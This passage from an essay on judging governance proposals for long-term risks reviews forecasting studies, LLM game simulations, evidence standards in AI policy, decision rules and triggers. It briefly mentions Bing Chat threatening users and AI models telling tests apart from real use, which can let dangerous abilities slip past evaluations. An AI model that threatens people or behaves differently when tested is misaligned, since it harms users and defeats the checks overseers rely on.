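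The result is less certain than it would be if the groups were independent, because each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Counting chains instead of groups leaves only twelve cases. Randomly shuffling the twelve results gives the represented chains an advantage at least this large about 3 per cent of the time. So the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

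The experiment tests whether appointing someone to speak for future people changes what the rest of the group wants, which is relevant to both futures assemblies and commissioners. John and MacAskill's argument depends on this effect, and Ireland's assembly couldn't provide evidence for it. But the representative made up a third of the group, equivalent to 40 members of a 120-member parliament, whereas Israel had one commissioner. Each student gave up about 300 yen (roughly $3), nobody lobbied the representative, and the group couldn't dismiss a representative who became a nuisance. Kamijo and colleagues add that students may have tried to please their professors, and that players could see the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room.

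Later experiments suggest that the identity of the beneficiaries matters. In the two studies reported in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025), with more than 3,000 participants, people chose more selfishly when the benefits would go to another group, which in the second study was another nation. Supporters of a global fund should therefore expect less sympathy for its beneficiaries than the Japanese students showed to other students. Small details can matter too. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) found that players saved more of a resource when they had a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it themselves, but not if they could hear people chatting.

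### Policy games

In a policy game, officials or experts play governments and companies in an invented crisis, and umpires decide what follows from each move. The players resemble real decision-makers more than students do, and they can do things the designers never thought of. A game can reveal, for instance, that each of two agencies expects the other to order a shutdown. Organisers rarely run the same game more than a few times, and the umpires' beliefs affect the outcome, so a game can't show how often this would happen.

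The organisers' beliefs can also affect the result of an exercise. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper led the enemy side and sank 16 US ships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, and the American side won. Because of these changes, the victory provided very little evidence that the American plan would work, although the first attack had revealed a weakness in it.

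Some games are instead meant to change the players. *The promise of future design*, a report by the British foresight organisation SOIF, describes the role play that grew out of the Japanese research as a way to change attitudes towards future generations. An official's enthusiasm after such a session is evidence that the session worked, but not that a new institution would work.

### Language models as stand-ins

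Language models can play the same game thousands of times at little cost, so researchers have used them in place of people. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the AI race game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, so a researcher's choice of model could largely determine the result.

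One model, GPT-5.4-nano, came close to the human average at 54 per cent, but it did not play like a person. The researchers identified eleven common patterns of play across all the games, and the human games included every one. Over half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of these patterns, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. This lack of variety matters for governance because a simulation whose players all behave like the typical person would have left out the greedy minority who emptied most of the pools in Hauser's experiment.

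A model may also make a sensible-looking move without correctly tracking the state of the game. When Pham and colleagues questioned Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent. Newer models would surely do better, but more accurate arithmetic won't make them more like people, who also make mistakes. Pham and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to repeat four classic experiments with language models. Three reproduced the human results, but the fourth did not because the models' answers were too accurate.

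The evidence about simulated states is older. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts showed a similar overall pattern of decisions, but the models could be more aggressive and differed significantly on individual actions.

Language models are more useful for finding loopholes in a rule than for predicting whether companies will comply with it, because a loophole exists whether or not the model behaves like a real company. If a model playing a chip company finds that it can legally avoid an inspection by splitting its data centre between two firms, the drafters can close that loophole before any company finds it. A simulation in which every company complies is much weaker evidence, since real companies may have goals that the model didn't simulate.

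## How accurate judgements made in advance have been

Researchers can check a prediction that companies will comply with a rule only after the rule is in force and somebody has recorded what the companies do. They have rarely been able to make such checks for measures against long-term risks, but they have done so for smaller measures by asking people to forecast the effects and comparing the forecasts with the results. Most of these measures were simpler than a new institution and showed results sooner, so forecasts about governance proposals will probably be less accurate.

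### Predicting what a nudge will do

A nudge tries to change behaviour without banning anything or altering prices much, for example with a reminder or a tiny reward. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a test of 53 four-week nudge programmes on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Teams of behavioural scientists had designed the programmes. Collins reports in *What we learn when we test everything* that members who received no messages went to the gym 1.48 times a week on average. Twenty-four of the programmes raised attendance by a statistically significant amount, between 0.14 and 0.40 extra visits a week. According to *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science*, the best one gave people a small reward for coming back after a missed workout, and only 8 per cent of the programmes still had a measurable effect after the four weeks.

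The researchers also asked outsiders, including academics and behavioural science practitioners, to predict the results. Timmerman Report's *Beware of the expert fallacy but don't fall into the cynicism trap* (2022) quotes the finding that there were "no robust correlations" between the predicted and actual effects, and that the predictions were "9.1 times too optimistic".

An assessor could roughly correct for the optimism by dividing every forecast by nine. The lack of correlation is a more serious problem because no correction can fix it. Choosing among the 53 programmes at random would have worked about as well as asking the forecasters, and choosing among proposals is a large part of an assessor's work. The programmes were hard to rank, though, because they all targeted the same people and even the best added less than half a visit a week. Forecasters might have had less trouble comparing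 a text message with a large cash payment.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares the forecasts of 90 practitioners with those of a model that predicted no effect from any of the programmes. The model was at least as accurate. Nearly half of the programmes worked, but their effects were small, so predicting no effect produced only small errors. If a programme adds 0.1 visits a week and an expert predicts 0.9, the expert is wrong by 0.8 visits and the model by 0.1.

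*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) shows where some of the optimism may come from. It compares trials published in academic journals with all the trials run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments. The units had run 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, and the comparison included them whether or not they succeeded. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the units' trials, so a reader who relied on the journals would have expected an effect about six times too large.

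"RCTs to Scale" (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares published trials of nudges with a complete set of 126 trials run by two US nudge units, and finds much larger effects in the published trials. It attributes about 70 per cent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. In a small trial, an effect has to look large to be statistically significant, so journals that mostly accept significant results will publish the trials in which chance inflated the effect. Published accounts of successful institutions may well have the same bias, and nobody has a complete record of institutions with which to correct it.

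DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the nudge units' results. Most overestimated the effects, but nudge practitioners were almost exactly right about the average, probably because they had learned from their own trials how small a typical effect is. Working in a field isn't enough, since the practitioners who misjudged the gym programmes also knew the subject. Accurate prediction seems to require unbiased results from similar measures, and nobody who designs parliaments for the future has them.

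### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

Regulators' cost estimates are closer to judgements about governance proposals because a new rule applies to a whole industry and companies can resist it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted and actual direct costs of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The prediction was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

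Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of a rule's total cost were often too high because the rule had reduced pollution by less than planned. Suppose a regulator expects a rule to remove 100,000 tonnes of a pollutant at $500 a tonne, which would cost $50 million. If companies remove only 70,000 tonnes, still at $500 a tonne, the cost is $35 million. The regulator has overestimated the cost by $15 million, but the public has also lost 30 per cent of the expected benefit. Harrington and colleagues attribute the smaller reductions to incomplete compliance and to the difficulty of knowing how much pollution there would have been without the rule.

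In other cases the forecast cost per tonne was too high, often because companies found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen, and the rule turned out better than its assessors expected. This happened especially with rules that used economic incentives. An overestimate of the total cost doesn't show whether a rule did better or worse than planned, so anyone checking an old forecast should compare its parts, as well as the total, with what happened.

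The count of 12 against 6 doesn't prove that the regulators were biased either. If a type of rule costs $80 million four times out of five and $180 million the fifth time, the average cost is $100 million. A regulator who always predicts $100 million will be right on average, but will overestimate the cost of four rules in every five. Some environmental laws also encourage regulators to publish a maximum instead of a best guess, which would make overestimates more common even if nobody misjudged the costs.

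Checks of this kind are still uncommon. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) looks for the causes of such errors using studies of 13 of the many significant rules issued by the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### Twenty-five years ahead

Most old forecasts about the distant future cannot be used to measure accuracy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that many were too vague for anyone to judge whether they came true, and that a government may since have stopped collecting the figures needed to check a forecast.

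*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts that were precise enough to check. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked experts how likely certain countries were to declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether certain borders would change. By 2022 the outcomes were known. The researchers chose topics that change slowly and left out countries such as Iceland, for which the answer was obvious.

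Each forecast received a Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table gives the results for 25 years.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
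|---|---|---|
| Questions on which a change happened | 12% | 23% |
| Brier score of specialists in the topic | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Brier score of other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Brier score for always predicting the actual rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Brier score for always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Average probability specialists gave to changes that happened | 72% | 37% |
| Average probability others gave to changes that happened | 52% | 41% |

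People forecasting 25 years ahead beat both simple rules on both topics, even though one rule used the actual rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on nuclear weapons also beat the other forecasters, and they did not do it by predicting change everywhere. When they called a change more likely than not, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. Specialists on borders did not beat the other forecasters.

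The evidence is thin, however. Only three of the countries declared and tested nuclear weapons: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The specialists' 72 per cent is an average of 34 forecasts about those three, made by at most 15 people. Tetlock and colleagues describe their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked how likely it was that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat. The specialists put the chance within 25 years at 11 per cent on average, and the others put it at 18 per cent. No such attack took place, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had happened before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else. A single event of the kind that long-term governance is meant to prevent could therefore have reversed the ranking. When forecasting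 the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same answer (40 and 42 per cent), so knowing which had been more accurate wouldn't have helped anyone choose between them.

In the study, averaging several people's forecasts gave better results than a typical individual achieved, and the benefit was greatest over 25 years. Assessors can do the same, but averaging cancels only errors that differ from person to person. If every forecaster is too optimistic, as most were about the gym programmes, the average will be too.

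All these questions were about what would happen, but an assessor needs to know what a measure would change. Someone could have seen in 1997 that North Korea would probably test a nuclear bomb and still had no idea whether a particular treaty would have stopped it.

### Forecasts of what safeguards would do

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had gained certain abilities, and again assuming that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

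The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also kept their models' parameters private and protected the models against tricks that bypass their safety rules, and if companies selling synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders. On the median figures, these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

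There is no result yet to compare this prediction with, and the result in 2028 won't be a useful test. Such an epidemic is unlikely with or without the safeguards, so a year without one would be almost no evidence that they had worked. Researchers could still test parts of the prediction, for instance by sending trial orders to suppliers and counting how many the screening catches.

One prediction in the survey has already proved wrong. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

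Forecasters in a later study erred in the opposite direction. In a randomised trial in summer 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks, some with the internet alone and others with AI models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three main tasks.

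| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest from the truth. They may have forgotten how hard it is for beginners. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small, and the trial's result depended on about five successful novices in one group and four in the other. The AI models are also now out of date. Even so, the two mistakes show that expert forecasts can't simply be multiplied by a standard correction. Experts had underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a written test, and a forecaster who learned from that would have raised the estimate for the laboratory, which was already too high.

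After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of a major outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They had disagreed widely in the original survey, where the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. People that far apart could disagree about whether a safeguard is essential or a waste of money.

### When other experts are the answer key

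When no outcome is available, researchers can compare one person's judgement with another's. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* to test whether AI models can tell good AI safety research proposals from poor ones. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

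Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, and agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident judgements, keeping only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time. These were the clearest cases, so two assessors comparing an ordinary pair of proposals should expect to agree less often.

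Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23 per cent of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21 per cent they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. In 17 per cent one of them had misread the proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which may explain some of the misreading.

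The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 per cent of the time. The others scored close enough to 50 per cent that they may have been guessing, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Reversing the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. With 92 pairs, luck alone can move a score by about ten points, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

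A low score shows that a model disagrees with these researchers, but nobody knows whether the researchers are right. Baig and colleagues measured agreement because there is no other standard for scoring answers to the hardest questions. Agreement would have been a bad measure for the laboratory trial, because the virologists overestimated the novices and a model trained to agree with them would have learned to do the same.

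*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. It starts from a point where an AI system working on a long task could go in either of two directions, runs both to the end, and marks the one with the better result as correct. A model is then scored on how often it picks that direction in advance. This tests accuracy, but it can't be used on governance proposals because nobody can return a country to the same starting point to try the other option.

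Even a model that judged research proposals accurately might be poor at judging governance proposals. Baig and colleagues based their proposals on human-written ones for projects of about four months, with one or two researchers. Such a team can start without parliamentary approval, and it runs its experiments on computers, which don't look for legal loopholes as people subject to a new rule might. If the project fails, the team has lost a few months and probably learned something. Whether a treaty works depends on governments that may refuse to sign it, cheat or leave, so anyone judging it also has to predict what those governments will do.

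### Do the criteria predict success?

Nobody seems to have tested whether proposals with a correct diagnosis, a complete mechanism and realistic assumptions succeed more often than others. The studies of nudges, regulations and nuclear weapons measured how accurate people were, without comparing people who used such criteria with people who didn't. The gym experiment gives a little reason to doubt that the criteria help, because 29 of the 53 programmes had no significant effect, even though behavioural scientists presumably had a mechanism in mind for each. However, having a mechanism in mind is much less demanding than writing out every step and looking for evidence against it.

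Researchers could now properly test whether the criteria improve forecasts about small measures. They could describe the nudge units' 126 trials to two groups of people who don't know the results, ask both groups to forecast them, have only one group work through the criteria first, and compare the groups' accuracy. The test would be much harder for institutions, because there are few results to use and anyone qualified to judge the Baruch Plan already knows that it failed.

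John's assessment of institutions for future generations is the closest thing to a test of such criteria on actual proposals, and he was disappointed with it. He finished the research in 2020 and released his notes in 2023 without completing the project. He had found few success stories and very little strong literature on how to build such institutions, and he thought the work less valuable than when he began. He still hoped someone would find better ideas, but thought extra effort would do more good in policy on existential risks, especially from AI.

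This is one person's opinion, but he had studied the subject for a long time and had good reason to want a better answer. He never developed the scoring system as far as he had intended, and he would not guarantee that it was "accurate, internally consistent, or informative". He advised readers to treat the scores as notes to himself.

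## How much evidence to demand before acting

A legislature with a bill in front of it has to pass it, reject it or wait, and waiting has consequences too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving rapidly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may expose people to serious harm.

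Waiting for more evidence helps only if someone is collecting it and will have it in time. Much of the debate over "evidence-based" AI policy is about whether this is happening.

### The case against a high standard

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a very high standard of evidence makes governments neglect certain risks. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's AI assistant Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the fault without publishing a report on its cause. Another reason is that some harms are harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still describe members of that group in subtly different terms.

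A danger that has never materialised leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this success contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Even if every flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹).

Industries have also demanded evidence to gain time. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print both remarks beside a 2024 letter opposing a California AI safety bill and invite readers to guess which is which.

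The resemblance shows that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that any particular call is one. The older cases also differ from AI because evidence of harm already existed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1954 study that found a 52 per cent higher death rate among smokers, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. These cases strongly support making companies reveal what they know, but give less support to restricting a technology because of a harm that nobody has found yet.

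Casper and colleagues mostly propose disclosure rules. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would produce the missing evidence. Their 15 goals include registering the most advanced systems with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025, and the UK had fully adopted one.

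Unless companies are required to document risks, they have a reason not to create the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later implicate the company in court. A company that follows this advice will have fewer dangers on file, and a government that waits for documented dangers will see less reason to act.

It goes too far to call the downside of registration practically negligible compared with the risks of AI. The downside should be compared with how much registration would reduce those risks. That reduction could also be negligible if no official reads the register. Incident reports have a different weakness, since a developer that searches hard for faults will report more of them than a careless one. If regulators treat a long list of incidents as a sign of bad practice, developers will learn to search less.

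### The case for a high standard

People who ask for stronger evidence often have burdensome restrictions in mind. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, but that article set a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". The California report, of which Bommasani was a lead writer, recommends disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, largely because present evidence is limited. The two sides therefore agree on many process rules and disagree mainly about when a government may restrict what developers build or release.

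Bommasani and colleagues also accept evidence besides observed harm, including historical comparisons, models and simulations. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. That prediction is unusually secure, however, because it comes from well-tested physics, and nobody has a theory of comparable quality about how governments will respond to a treaty.

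Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to restrictions that governments justify by the estimated chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that nobody can adequately explain these estimates. No past case is similar enough to base them on, and there is no theory for AI like the one that lets astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

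A forecaster's track record is little help in judging their estimates of very rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another gives the same answers but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and by at most 0.01. The Brier score squares that difference, so their expected scores on such a question differ by at most 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score better.

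They want governments to choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and that a policy should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is reasonable for ordinary legislation but less obviously fair when the people who would suffer from a catastrophe never agreed to bear the risk.

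A government also can't avoid relying on some probability, even if it never states one. Suppose a restriction costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs 1,000. It is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.2 per cent, since 0.5 × 0.002 × 1,000 = 1. A government that rejects it to save the cost is acting as if the chance were lower. Rough estimates can be good enough if nearly all of them fall on the same side of the threshold. The tournament's estimates don't, because at least a quarter of the superforecasters put the chance close to zero.

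The claim in that example to halve the risk is at least as doubtful as any estimate of the risk itself. Another reader pointed out that for AI, even the level of risk without any safety effort is unclear, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them.

The calculation also becomes useless when the stakes are set high enough. If the catastrophe would do a trillion units of harm, a two-in-a-trillion chance of it justifies the restriction, and hardly any evidence could count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) models attempts to improve the very distant future. The case for them looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but on some plausible views of the world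 it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs. The practical problem for an assessor is that nobody can rule out a two-in-a-trillion chance that the restriction itself would cause the catastrophe.

### Stronger assumptions, weaker conclusions

The economist Charles Manski studies how to give policy advice when the data can't settle a question. His "law of decreasing credibility" is that the stronger an analyst's assumptions, the less credible the conclusions. Strong assumptions are tempting because they produce exact answers. In March 2010 the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that a health care reform would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, predicted an increase of $562 billion. Manski (2011) points out in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* that each figure may follow logically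 from its own assumptions, but that neither came with a range.

Manski's alternative is to start with the weakest assumptions, report the range of results they allow, and then add stronger ones. He and Daniel Nagin did this with records of young offenders in Utah. Without assumptions about how judges chose sentences, the records supported only weak conclusions about whether confinement leads to more crime. The results suggested that confining every offender would increase reoffending if judges had chosen the sentences that minimised it, but would reduce reoffending if judges had confined only the offenders they considered high-risk.

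In an invented example, 40 of 100 laboratories follow a voluntary safety rule. Last year 4 of these 40 had a serious accident, and so did 18 of the other 60. A legislator wants to know how many of the 100 would have had a serious accident if the law had required them all to follow the rule.

| Assumptions | Laboratories with an accident |
|---|---|
| None about the other 60 | 4 to 64 |
| The rule never causes an accident | 4 to 22 |
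| The same, and the other 60 would do no better under the rule than the volunteers | 10 to 22 |
| The other 60 would do exactly as well under the rule as the volunteers | 10 |

The actual total was 22, so without assumptions the data can't show whether the law would help or do harm. In the second row, the 42 other laboratories that avoided an accident would still have avoided one, which leaves at most 18 accidents among the 60. The third row adds a minimum of six accidents, a tenth of the 60, because a tenth of the volunteers had one. The last row gives the exact figure a minister would like to quote, but it is hard to believe because careful laboratories were probably the first to volunteer. A reader who sees the whole table can stop at the last assumption that seems reasonable.

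A forecast for a rule that no laboratory has tried would start with a range of 0 to 100, and only assumptions could narrow it. An assessor should therefore list the assumptions next to any forecast for an untried governance proposal. Officials may not welcome a range. Manski repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which President Lyndon Johnson told an economist who offered him one, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." But the UK government already asks departments to give upper and lower bounds as well as a central estimate when they assess the impact of a bill.

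### Deciding by regret

A government that has only a range of possible outcomes still needs a rule for choosing among its options. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) recommends the minimax-regret rule when nobody can defend a set of probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

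The losses in this table are purely illustrative. Inaction loses 10 whatever the measure would have done.

| | Measure works | Measure does nothing | Measure backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from inaction | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loss from adoption | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Regret of inaction | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret of adoption | 0 | 1 | 7 |

An assessor who considers only the first two possibilities will recommend adoption, because its maximum regret is 1 and that of inaction is 5. Adding the possibility of a backfire raises the maximum regret of adoption to 7, which makes inaction the better choice, even though the measure is the same and nobody has learned how likely a backfire is. The first recommendation was wrong by the assessor's own rule because the list of possibilities was incomplete. Doctors left out a possibility in the same way when they thought only about how the heart drugs should prevent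 deaths.

The rule is just as sensitive to overlooked benefits. Suppose a supporter adds a worse disaster, in which inaction loses 30 and adoption loses 20. The maximum regret of inaction is now 10, and the rule selects adoption again. Anyone who could add possibilities freely could use the rule to block or justify any measure. An assessor should therefore ask for a mechanism before adding a harm to the table, and hold that mechanism to the same standard as the one for the benefit.

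Even rough probabilities can change the answer. In the original table, if the measure has a 50 per cent chance of working, adopting it has the lower expected loss unless the chance of a backfire is more than one in three. A government that could defend the 50 per cent estimate and a backfire risk below one in three would have good reason to adopt the measure despite the larger maximum regret.

Sometimes the government can also adopt the measure in only part of the country. Manski shows that, when losses rise in proportion to the share of the population covered, the share that minimises maximum regret is the maximum regret of inaction divided by the sum of the maximum regrets of inaction and full adoption. Here that is 5/(5 + 7), or about 42 per cent. The maximum regret then falls to about 2.9, compared with 5 for inaction and 7 for full adoption. If the government chooses the regions at random,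 the rollout also serves as an experiment, and the government can raise or lower the share as results come in. This suits a school programme much better than a treaty on the atmosphere, which cannot be applied to only part of it.

### Steps that a government can undo

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a dilemma about controlling technology. People can control a technology early on but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow (Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects become visible only as people build it into products and use it widely.

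The internet shows how hard it can be to control a technology once it is widely used. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a student's program spread out of his control and compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Many of the security weaknesses remained when the internet became commercial, because so much depended on the original design. Ignorance was only part of the problem, since researchers had warned about poor computer security in the 1970s, when changes would have been cheaper. Policy-makers mostly responded to individual incidents.

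Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later. He recommended keeping several technical options open, and Genus and Stirling add that many small units leave more options than a few very large ones. The same advice applies to governance proposals, because institutions become entrenched too. A new agency acquires a budget, staff and perhaps companies that profit from its rules, and the staff and companies may defend it even if it achieves nothing. Political sustainability, as Caney calls it, is therefore a risk when the evidence is weak. A government can start with a version that is easy to repeal and make it permanent only if early results are good, though a hostile successor may repeal it first.

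Pilots can test the early steps of a mechanism even when the final outcome is decades away. The planners of an international AI agency could hide unregistered chips in data centres in a few willing countries and count how many the inspectors find. A poor result would be a strong reason to redesign the inspections, but a good one wouldn't show that an unwilling government would let the inspectors in.

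Expiry dates force a legislature to decide again, but it may not look at the evidence when it does. The UK's income tax legally expires every year, and Parliament has routinely renewed it since 1842. Congress let the US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004, after ten years, although government-funded researchers had reported that it was too early to judge its effect on gun crime definitively. Any expiry date for a measure against a long-term risk will arrive before the outcome does, so the law should state which intermediate results would justify renewal.

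**Triggers** commit someone now to act later if stated evidence appears. For example, Anthropic had promised extra safeguards for any AI model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it added them to Claude Opus 4 because its tests could not rule out that the model needed them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did something similar that year. The wording of a trigger matters because the same test results would have led to no action if Anthropic had required proof that the model was dangerous.

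A trigger can fail if the test behind it misses a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could happen because AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Measures of danger also become outdated, and the California report recommends a way to revise or replace them. But a company that can revise its own trigger can also loosen it when it becomes inconvenient, so someone outside the company should have to approve any change.

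The trigger must also leave enough time to act. If a treaty relies on tamper-resistant chip meters, which are still years from wide use, a warning two years before the danger would come too late. Governments could fund research on the meters now, which commits them to very little, and limit AI training only once the trigger occurs.

The strongest objection to gradualism is that some risks allow no trial. If the first failure of a safeguard could kill most of humanity, assessors can't wait to learn from it. They have to rely on tests of the parts, near misses and models, and weigh the consequences of being wrong in each direction. Even then, one option is often easier to undo than the other. Once a company has published an AI model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it can't recall the copies. A six-month delay postpones the model's benefits, but the company can still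 publish afterwards. A government therefore needs less evidence of danger to order the delay than to ban publication permanently. To keep repeated delays from becoming a ban, it should state at the start what evidence would end them.

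## Two AI governance proposals assessed by these criteria

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a law requiring short delays by the leading American AI developers. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect governments to restrain themselves for fear that rivals would sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI. No government has tried either plan, although Anthropic adopted a weaker version of Amodei's delay for itself in November 2026.

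### MAIM: deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, rivals would sabotage the project. A state that expects this has little reason to make the bid. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

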